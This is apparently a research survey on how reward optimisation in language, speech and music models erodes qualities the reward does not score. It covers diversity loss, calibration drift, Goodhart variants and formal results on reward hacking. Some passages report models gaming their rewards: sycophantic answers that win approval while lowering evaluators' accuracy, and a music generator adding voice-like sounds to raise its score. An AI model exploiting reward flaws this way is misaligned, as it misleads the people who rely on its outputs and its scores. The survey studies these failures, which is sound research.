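Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preference is for typical text. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may pick the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues measure how conventional an answer y is by its log probability under the reference model, which gives the reward

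r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_ref(y))

= π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β),

where ∝ means "equal after scaling the probabilities to sum to one". Among equally useful answers the last factor is the same for all, so training simply raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes the distribution sharper. The table shows the effect on three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

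| Power | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 38% |
| 2 (α = β) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 50% |
| 5 (α = 4β) | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 85% |

Liu, Fang and colleagues deliberately sharpened CosyVoice 2's speech in the same way, with a power of about 1.2, to reduce transcription errors. In creative writing, where many answers are equally good, the same operation removes variety without any benefit.

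Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had equal correctness ratings, but people tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base model of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from the base model of GLM 4.5 (both ± 0.07).

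This is better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is. Equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a fluent, well-organised answer is likely to be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. With β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 in the derivation gives a power of 6.7. If the bias applies to the per-token average instead, its effect on 100-token answers is one hundredth as strong, and the power is only about 1.06.

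### Repetition within and between models

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n and RLHF on summarising texts and following instructions. RLHF models did better on inputs unlike their training data, but their answers to any one input varied much less than those of models with supervised fine-tuning alone.

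Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested a wider range of finished models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, and still did in 61% with min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety.

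Different models also produced similar outputs, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Nearly all the metaphors about time fell into two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a small one in which it is a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

Randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but comparing against them exaggerates the convergence, because even original answers to the same prompt share a topic. Jiang and colleagues warn against using this baseline for same-prompt answers. The experiment also tested finished models, so it cannot show which stage of training made them repetitive.

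The team also collected ratings from 25 people for each answer, and found that reward models tracked those ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A single score per answer cannot show that half the raters love an answer and half dislike it.

### Measuring similarity by content and by form

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked how well embedding similarity matches people's judgments of similarity. Eight annotators judged 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their judgments of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches the answers sentence by sentence. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.14 with their judgments of similarity in form, such as length and the use of lists.

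They then compared 15 open models from five families, one per family for each year from 2024 to 2026, on 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but differences between models grew on 14 of 21. Different models' answers moved 10% closer together when measured by embeddings, but 9.6% further apart when matched sentence by sentence.

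The evidence for repetition within a model is therefore stronger than the evidence that all models are converging. Qiu and colleagues could not hold model size or architecture constant from year to year, so neither trend can be attributed to preference training alone.

### Which stage of training narrows the outputs

Some developers publish intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can measure how much diversity is lost at each training stage. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 continue poems, and defined diversity as one minus the average embedding similarity. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Each stage roughly halved what was left, but about 70% of the total loss came before any preference training, so bias in preference data cannot explain that part.

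Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, attribute even more of the loss of variety to the earlier stages of training. They tested two sizes each of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 on Jiang's 100 requests. For most requests, the average similarity was already above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages raised it only modestly. Part of the disagreement with Zhang comes from how the change is expressed. A fall in diversity from 20.8% to 10.8% is a drop of about half, but the same change sounds modest when expressed as a rise in similarity from 0.79 to 0.89.

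To test whether fine-tuning creates the convergence, Fortier and colleagues trained the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including a few metaphors, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model did not learn the sandwich metaphor and still wrote about a river in 48% of its metaphors for time. It needed five to seven copies of such an implausible metaphor to learn it, but only one copy of a plausible metaphor.

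The base model could also converge before any fine-tuning. When asked to complete "Time is", it compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." preceded the same request, 87% of its metaphors were about a river. A prompt that imitated a chatbot was thus enough to bring out an image the model already favoured. The evidence covers metaphors on only five topics, and the fine-tuning data was tiny by commercial standards. The results are compatible with the sharpening argument, in which training amplifies whatever the reference model already favours, but they show that raters are not needed to produce the effect.

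The training data also matters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages. Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning and Instruct lost most of its diversity in DPO, but they ended at similar levels. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased Think's diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises results by Liu, who found instead that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also be more varied than the data they should imitate, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

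Preference training seems to make the content of different models' outputs more similar. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the average embedding distance fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, and sentence-by-sentence matching showed the same trend. Over the same stages, however, the models' openings, closings and use of headers became more distinctive.

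### When less variety means fewer bad answers

A base model may look varied partly because many of its outputs are incoherent or off topic, each in its own way. Removing them lowers measured diversity, but users lose nothing. Suppose a base model writes 100 stories, of which 30 are usable and all different. A preference-trained model writes 90 usable stories, but half of them repeat stories in the other half. The second model is more repetitive, but it produces 45 different usable stories instead of 30.

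Shypula and colleagues measured variety among good outputs. According to Fortier and colleagues, Shypula's group found that preference-trained models can outperform both base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning on this measure. A fall in raw diversity is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the experiment first removes bad outputs. Qiu and colleagues filtered out irrelevant and incomplete answers before comparing models, so fewer failures of that kind do not fully explain the repetition they found over successive years.

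### Variety that a different prompt recovers

Much of the missing variety is still in the model. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer, and called the method verbalized sampling. On the poem task, it raised the diversity of the DPO-trained Tülu 3 from 10.8% to about 30%, two thirds of the base model's level. People also rated pairs of jokes as less similar with verbalized sampling (3.01) than with ordinary prompts (1.83), on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

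Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so most of that gain came from requesting several at once. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the ratings were 1.90 for ordinary prompts, 2.07 for a plain list and 2.39 for verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. After up to 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked only to list them all and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

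The probabilities a model states can differ greatly from how often it gives each answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states one at a time, models kept answering California and Texas, but the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out for the states were close to their frequencies in a large text collection. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the intended distribution. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), all seven frontier models failed to choose at random when told to, and the stronger, more aligned ones deviated most. This result doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of greater capability.

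### Confidence after reward training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the probability that GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers against how often those answers were correct. The average gap, known as the expected calibration error, rose from 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) in the pre-trained model to 0.074 (7.4 points) after post-training. The plots cover one old model and one type of question, and they do not separate the effects of reward training from those of supervised fine-tuning.

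Even a perfect reward can have this effect. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question with A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, matching how often each is right. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model can't distinguish the questions where A is right from those where B is right, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. At β = 0.2, the exact solution multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4/0.2), about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.95. The model now gets more questions right because it picks A more often, but A is still right only 70% of the time.

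Loss of variety matters to anyone who estimates a model's confidence by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports Liu's finding that, after alignment, the sampled answers all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Such agreement may reflect sharpening rather than knowledge. The paper's summary of Liu's result gives no accuracy figures, so it does not show how often the unanimous answers were wrong.

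Stated confidence is easier to protect, because a reward can score it one answer at a time if someone knows the correct answers. If a model states confidence c, and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward

1 − (c − o)²

has its highest average when c equals the real chance of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.79 if it says 70% and 0.70 if it says 100%. Ordinary approval ratings contain no such incentive.

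### DRAGON: rewarding sets of music clips

No similar formula works for variety, because variety exists only across a set of outputs. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a training method for music generators that can use the score of a whole set of clips as its reward.

Each clip's contribution to the score is hard to work out. For every prompt in a batch, the generator makes two clips, one for each of two sets. The program scores both sets and labels the higher-scoring one positive and the other negative. For each prompt in turn, it then swaps the two clips between the sets and keeps the swap if the positive set's score rises. After one pass through the prompts, training makes the generator more likely to produce the clips in the positive set and less likely to produce those in the negative set. A pleasant clip can end up in the negative set if it duplicates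 the rest.

One of the rewards was the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different clips would be as diverse as the set. It starts from a table of the cosine similarities between all the clips' CLAP representations. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table, scaled to add up to one, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

Two unrelated clips score 2 and two identical ones score 1. Two clips with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and score about 1.4.

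Training on the Vendi score alone, which measures variety, raised it by 41%. But noise and distortion also add variety, and the music became distorted and scored lower on the team's aesthetics predictor, a network trained on listeners' ratings. Both scores rose when each training step used one of the two, chosen at random.

Bai and colleagues also compared two otherwise similar rewards, one for single clips and one for sets of clips. Both used Fréchet audio distance, which depends on the average and spread of each collection. The single-clip reward cut each clip into pieces and compared them with the whole reference collection. Over eight versions of each reward, the Vendi score fell by an average of 17.7% with the single-clip reward and 3.2% with the set reward. A likely reason is that the single-clip reward pushes every clip towards the same target, whereas the set reward allows clips to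 differ as long as the set has the right spread.

A set-level reward is still a proxy, however. One model was trained to match a collection of licensed music, as represented by the generator's own audio encoder. Its clips were closer to that collection than the untrained model's in 70.5% of random groups of 40 clips when measured with that encoder, but in only 1.0% when measured with CLAP. Another model was trained to match captions written by a language model. It beat the untrained model on its own reward in 99.8% of groups, but in at most 1.3% when its clips were compared with real music using CLAP.

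In a listening test, 21 people compared five-second excerpts from two of the trained models with excerpts from the untrained one. They preferred the model trained on the aesthetics predictor in 60.2% of pairs, although the predictor had scored that model higher in 85.2%. They preferred the other model, trained on single-clip Fréchet distance, in 61.0%. Neither model was trained on a set-level reward, so the test did not measure whether listeners hear the variety that such rewards preserve.

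## Why unmeasured qualities fall: what the cases share and what theory shows

In all seven cases, training raised a score while something people wanted got worse. The table gives one result from each case. Its last column builds on Wahi's distinction between requirements that a scorer omits and requirements that it assesses incorrectly. Variety needs a third category, because even a perfect score for single outputs would not measure it.

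| Case | Reward | What rose | What fell | How the fall came to light | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Reward model imitating a simulated judge | Proxy score | Judge's own score, after an initial rise | Running the judge throughout | Mis-scored |
| Noise removal | PESQ | PESQ, 1.97 to 3.82 | Expert ratings, to below the noisy originals | Blind listening | Mis-scored |
| Speech synthesis | Transcription accuracy | Accuracy (errors 2.90% to 2.20%) | Natural pitch and flow, Elo 1150 to 754 | Blind listening | Omitted |
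| Expressive speech | Learned score for speech to older adults | Score, and length of silences | Listeners' ratings, 3.55 to 2.70 | Listening test | Mis-scored |
| Music | Audiobox | Audiobox, by 9% | Caption match (CLAP), by 8% | Other automatic evaluators | Omitted |
| Human approval | Reward model fitted to human judgments | Approval, by 6 points | Evaluators' accuracy, 57% to 42% | Known correct answers | Mis-scored |
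| Variety | Preference pairs | Fit to preferences | Diversity of poems, 20.8% to 10.8% | Comparing many outputs | Invisible in any single output |

Nobody could have found these problems from the reward alone. The evidence of harm is weakest for music, where no listeners heard these models' output.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relationship between a goal and its proxy.

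Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing outputs with high scores then selects partly for noise that happened to raise the score, so the chosen outputs are worse than their scores suggest. Every inexact measure has this effect. With ordinary noise, however, quality still rises, so this variant alone does not explain the falls in the table.

In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to cases where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was built for. The voice for older listeners is the clearest example, because training made its pauses much longer than those in the recordings its reward model had learned from.

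Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something linked to it, without affecting the goal in the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which does not increase what the students know. The loud click that de Oliveira and colleagues inserted into noisy recordings likewise raised PESQ without removing any noise. Gao and colleagues describe a subtler version for text. If informative answers tend to be longer, a proxy may learn to reward length, but making an answer longer need not make it more informative.

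Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Without intending to, a model can also raise its score in a way its developers overlooked, as the instrumental music generator did when it added voice-like sounds. This counts as adversarial only if one regards the trained model as an agent.

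Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme fits some of the cases badly. It does consider a goal that depends on something the metric ignores, but it treats the missing factor as extra noise or as a flaw in the model of how the metric relates to the goal. The main problem with the Korean voice is that the missing quality may make speech harder to transcribe, and neither description captures this. Sycophancy is not a clear case of extremal Goodhart, because raters already showed a modest preference for agreement among ordinary answers. Wahi points out that optimisation can concentrate a model on an error close to its starting point, without taking it anywhere unfamiliar. Variety doesn't fit at all if the scheme assigns a goal value to each output separately.

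### The direction in which a quality moves

A short calculation predicts the direction of change better than these labels do. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Let λ = 1/β. As λ increases, the probability of each output y changes at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − average reward). The average of any quality q, whether or not the reward scores it, therefore changes at the rate

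d(average q)/dλ = Cov(q, r),

where the covariance is over outputs of the current policy for a given prompt. The quality falls exactly when the policy's better outputs, as judged by q, tend to have lower rewards. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a condition of the same form to find the peak for a softened version of best-of-n.

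The covariance can change sign during optimisation, as in Gans's three-output example. At first, most of the probability that leaves the mediocre output B goes to the good output A, so quality improves. Once B has almost no probability left, probability moves from A to the bad output C, and the covariance is negative. Quality peaks at 0.862 when β is about 0.035, and falls as β decreases further.

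The same could happen in a voice model. A would be a lively reading, B a garbled one, and C a monotone one that the recogniser transcribes slightly more reliably than A. Training would first remove garbled speech, improving both accuracy and naturalness, and then favour monotone speech over lively speech. This could explain why Liu, Hu and colleagues got a better result than Shin and colleagues, but neither team measured the covariance between reward and prosody.

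The formula also identifies cases without divergence. A constant error leaves every covariance unchanged. And if a quality has a positive covariance with the reward among the policy's outputs, it improves even though nobody scores it. In the experiments by Liu, Hu and colleagues, naturalness rose when the reward included the recogniser's confidence. But a covariance that is positive in the reference model may not stay positive for the rest of the run, as Gans's example shows.

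### Qualities that compete for limited resources

One source of negative covariance is competition for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, where people always prefer more of each but limited resources prevent them all from increasing indefinitely. The reward covers only some of the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum.

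If optimisation converges, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the reward, so the process would not yet have reached the optimum.

For example, suppose utility is √a + √b, where a + b = 1, and the reward depends only on a. As optimisation raises a from 0.3, utility changes as follows.

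| a (rewarded) | b (unrewarded) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The first steps help because a is scarce at the start, and an extra unit of a scarce attribute is worth more. After a = 0.5, each step loses more than it gains, and the net loss grows as b runs out. Moving the last tenth of the resource from b to a accounts for 0.26 of the total fall of 0.41.

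Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that utility can fall below any chosen level. This requires that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that an unrewarded attribute can fall far enough. In the example above, b cannot fall below zero, so utility never drops below 1.

They also show when optimising an incomplete reward helps. If the unrewarded attributes stay fixed, and the reward values the rest as people do, every gain in reward is a gain in utility. A small gain in reward also raises utility if the reward covers the attributes that are worth most per unit of resource at that moment and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. At a = 0.3, a marginal unit of a is worth 0.91 and one of b is worth 0.60, so the reward should cover a. Beyond a = 0.5, it should switch to b. By this reasoning, rewarding accuracy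 makes sense for a voice that often garbles words, but less sense for the Korean voice, which had few errors left to remove.

It is unclear how well the theorem applies to speech models. Human recordings in expressive styles were harder to transcribe than ordinary speech, which suggests some trade-off between expression and measured accuracy. But a model that still makes avoidable mistakes can improve on both. The theorem also describes an optimiser that reaches the maximum reward, whereas early stopping or a KL penalty can halt training long before an unrewarded quality reaches its minimum.

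### Rewards that can never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that there is hardly ever a simplified reward that is always safe to increase. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

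If the robot may choose at random, this second proxy also fails. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time. It averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true value. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the true value falls to 1. Generative models choose outputs at random, so this case applies to them.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers any set of policies in which every probability has some room to vary. On such a set, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof is simplest when one can mix whole policies. It starts with a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and mixes them in varying proportions. Any other policy has the same true reward as one of these mixtures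 and the same proxy reward as a possibly different one. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other. Unhackability rules that out, so the two mixtures must be the same and the two rewards must rank all policies identically.

The result still holds when the policies are restricted to those that do well on the proxy, or to those within a limit on KL divergence, because their probabilities can still vary.

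With a finite list of policies, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward usually exist. The original theorem was slightly too broad, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by excluding policies whose behaviour varies along a single line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that isn't indifferent between them must either agree with the true preference or reverse it. The theorem does not guarantee that the proxy a developer actually uses is unhackable.

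Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Training may never reach the policies that reveal the conflict between the proxy and the true reward. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Gans's proxy is hackable, yet optimising it moderately raised true quality.

### Noise and rare, very large errors

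The harm an error does depends on its distribution and on whether it is related to quality. Suppose the reward is V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error. In the exact solution, the factor exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). The error's factor does not change the distribution of V, so at a given β the policy reaches the same average quality as it would with a perfect reward.

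Noise in the reward causes extra drift, because the policy also moves towards outputs whose scores are too high by chance. If quality and error both follow bell curves and the error has half the variance of quality, a policy at a given KL divergence gets 82% of the improvement that a perfect reward would give.

Splitting the factor in this way works only if the average of exp(X/β) is finite. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with heavy-tailed error, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence close to zero, with almost no gain in quality.

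Their proof moves a tiny amount of probability onto outputs with enormous errors. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to 1 in 10,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, increases its average reward by about 150. The KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats because the change affects so few outputs. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08. The other 9,999 in 10,000 outputs are no better than before. A chi-squared penalty would penalise this shift far more heavily.

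The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may well find other policies. They looked for heavy tails in two reward models for text. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a version of Llama. An adversarial search found text with unusually high scores, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using the best such text 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a small part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out worse ones.

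If errors in text reward models are not heavy-tailed, something else must explain the falling scores that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, though they note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

The paper gives an example in which proxy error limits quality even though it averages zero. True quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs whose quality is outside the range from −1 to 1, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 for those inside it. Nearly all extremely high scores therefore belong to mediocre outputs whose scores were raised by noise. The paper says that average quality approaches 0 as the score increases. The correct limit is 1, the top of the noisy range, but the conclusion stands because average quality would have risen without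 limit if the noise had been independent of quality.

Two papers from the École Polytechnique reach related conclusions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful, and show that the tail of the error determines which applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. For bell curves centred on zero, they find that the average goal among outputs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

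m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps this slope positive. Without that assumption, optimisation can do harm even when neither tail is heavy. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, each extra point on the proxy lowers quality by a quarter of a point. Bell curves still give a straight-line relationship, so they can't produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, which requires a slope that changes as the proxy score increases.

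Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a benign form, in which the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the highest-scoring outputs while the goal keeps rising. So a reward model that can barely rank a policy's latest outputs may not have done any damage. Less intuitively, in their heavy-tailed example, where large errors tend to come with low quality, average quality falls to zero faster when the tail of the error is lighter. How error and quality are linked can therefore matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

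### The shape of the curve

Khalaf and colleagues classify how true quality can change as optimisation gets stronger. For best-of-n, they rank all possible outputs by proxy score and consider the true quality at each rank. Drawing more candidates shifts the selection towards the top of the ranking. The shape of the true-quality curve then depends on how quality changes at the two ends of the ranking.

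| Path of true quality | Moving up from the lowest proxy scores | Approaching the highest proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Quality rises | Quality rises |
| Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") | Quality rises | Quality falls |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | Quality falls | Quality rises |
| Immediate decline | Quality falls | Quality falls |

Even when a proxy is right about most outputs, optimising harder for it can eventually lower true quality. Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy agree with true quality except among the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where they reversed the relationship. From about 50 draws onwards, a gentler selection rule achieved 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

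Their theorem that the curve can turn at most once for any true reward with upper and lower limits is too strong. Suppose true quality is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, average quality is 0.40 with one draw, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.63 with 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The claim does hold for best-of-n if true quality turns at most once along the proxy ranking. Even then, the peak may correspond to fewer than one draw, in which case a developer would see only a decline.

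It is therefore reasonable to expect a single peak when the proxy error is simple, and the text results of Gao and colleagues fit this expectation, but a single peak is not mathematically guaranteed.

### How well the assumptions match the cases

The results on KL penalties apply most directly to language models and to voice models trained with such a penalty, though real training only approximates the exact solution. They do not apply to the PESQetarian, because that network produced one output for each recording and had no reference model, so only the metric tied it to ordinary speech.

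Heavy-tailed error cannot explain the falls in most of the speech and music cases because the rewards had upper limits. The Korean voice's reward and CLAP, which is a cosine similarity, cannot exceed 1, and PESQ cannot exceed 4.5. Listeners' ratings still fell sharply in two of these cases. So a limit on the reward prevents the unlimited scores that Kwa and colleagues describe, but not harm. Text reward models usually have no such limit. The available tests suggest that their scores have light tails, although these tests do not measure the errors themselves.

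The reward's error is clearly not independent of quality when the reward is human approval, since raters favour agreement whether or not it is correct. The same is probably true for speech, because a recogniser that favours flat readings makes errors that are negatively related to naturalness. None of the speech or music experiments measured this relationship directly. To measure it, researchers would need listeners to rate the unrewarded quality in samples from several stages of training, and would then compare those ratings with the samples' rewards. A negative covariance at an early stage would indicate harm before average ratings had fallen far.

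Most of the speech experiments compared only a few versions, often one before and one after training. The Korean voice's lower rating could reflect either an immediate decline or an early improvement followed by a collapse. Stopping earlier would have helped only in the second case. There is slightly more evidence for music. MusicRL's user-preference score began to fall only well into training on sound quality, but that score came from a reward model, not from listeners.

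## Training on several rewards at once

If training damages a quality that the reward omits, the obvious remedy is to score that quality as well. The covariance formula shows when this works. Suppose the reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where r₁ is the original reward, r₂ scores the neglected quality, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. As optimisation gets stronger, the average of r₂ changes at the rate

w₂ · Var(r₂) + w₁ · Cov(r₁, r₂).

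The first term is positive, so the new score rises if the new reward's weight, w₂, is large enough to offset any conflict with the original reward. If the two rewards have the same spread and a correlation of −0.3, w₂ must be more than 0.3 times the original reward's weight, w₁. The covariance changes during training, so a weight that is large enough at first may later be too small.

A quality q that neither reward scores changes at the rate w₁ · Cov(q, r₁) + w₂ · Cov(q, r₂), so adding r₂ can improve q, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The new reward is also a proxy with its own errors. Adding speaker similarity to the Korean voice's reward raised similarity scores, but the voice still ran on past the end of its text. The seven-part music rubric included caption match, but caption match got worse when Qwen2-Audio was the judge.

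### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

Most developers multiply each reward by a weight and add the results. The weights can be misleading with GRPO, because it compares outputs for the same prompt, and a reward affects that comparison only to the extent that it varies between those outputs.

Suppose two independent rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.2. Their variances are 0.0004 and 0.04, so the reward with the larger spread supplies 99% of the variance of the total. If both follow bell curves, the total ranks two outputs in the same order as the wider reward 97% of the time, but agrees with the narrower reward only 53% of the time. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does not fix this, because it rescales the total rather than each reward. The narrower reward would need ten times the weight to have equal influence. PESQ dominates the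 composite speech metrics for the same reason, and *Decomposer* (2026) warns of the effect in GRPO training on several rewards.

The imbalance also appeared in *FlowTTS-GRPO*, where Wang and colleagues rewarded speaker similarity, transcription accuracy and DNSMOS, a predicted rating of audio quality. DNSMOS varied more than similarity. When they added the raw scores, DNSMOS improved quickly and similarity slowly, so they divided each reward by its standard deviation over the current batch before applying the weights.

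### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate GRPO advantage for each reward, using that reward's own mean and standard deviation within the group. It then adds these advantages together and rescales the totals across the whole batch.

The table shows the effect on four outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards, before the final rescaling.

| Output | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalised separately |
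|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Outputs A, B and C have the same total reward, so ordinary GRPO gives them the same advantage. Normalising each reward separately gives A a higher advantage than B or C, because passing on reward 1 is rarer in this group.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that summing rewards before normalising gives the same training signal to every combination with the same total, whereas normalising each reward separately usually gives them different signals. If the weighted total expresses what the developer wants, outputs with equal totals are equally good, so they don't need different signals. Liu and colleagues, however, regard the missing distinction as lost information. In effect, separate normalisation changes the weights from group to group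 so that every reward has the same spread.

GDPO also preserves less of the difference between outputs' rewards than the paper claims. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. They write that GDPO would give these outputs non-zero advantages. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but they cancel exactly when added with equal weights.

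GDPO still performed better overall in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to call software tools, with one reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and another of 0 or 1 for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with ordinary GRPO; the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On mathematics problems, GDPO did better in most comparisons.

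Cai and colleagues, who built the compact voice-cloning model Audio8-TTS, argue against separate advantages. If a score hardly varies within a group, separate normalisation stretches tiny differences until they count as much as large differences in another score. Yet their own formula also standardises each score within the group. What sets it apart is a minimum value for the divisor:

z = (score − group mean) / max(group standard deviation, minimum).

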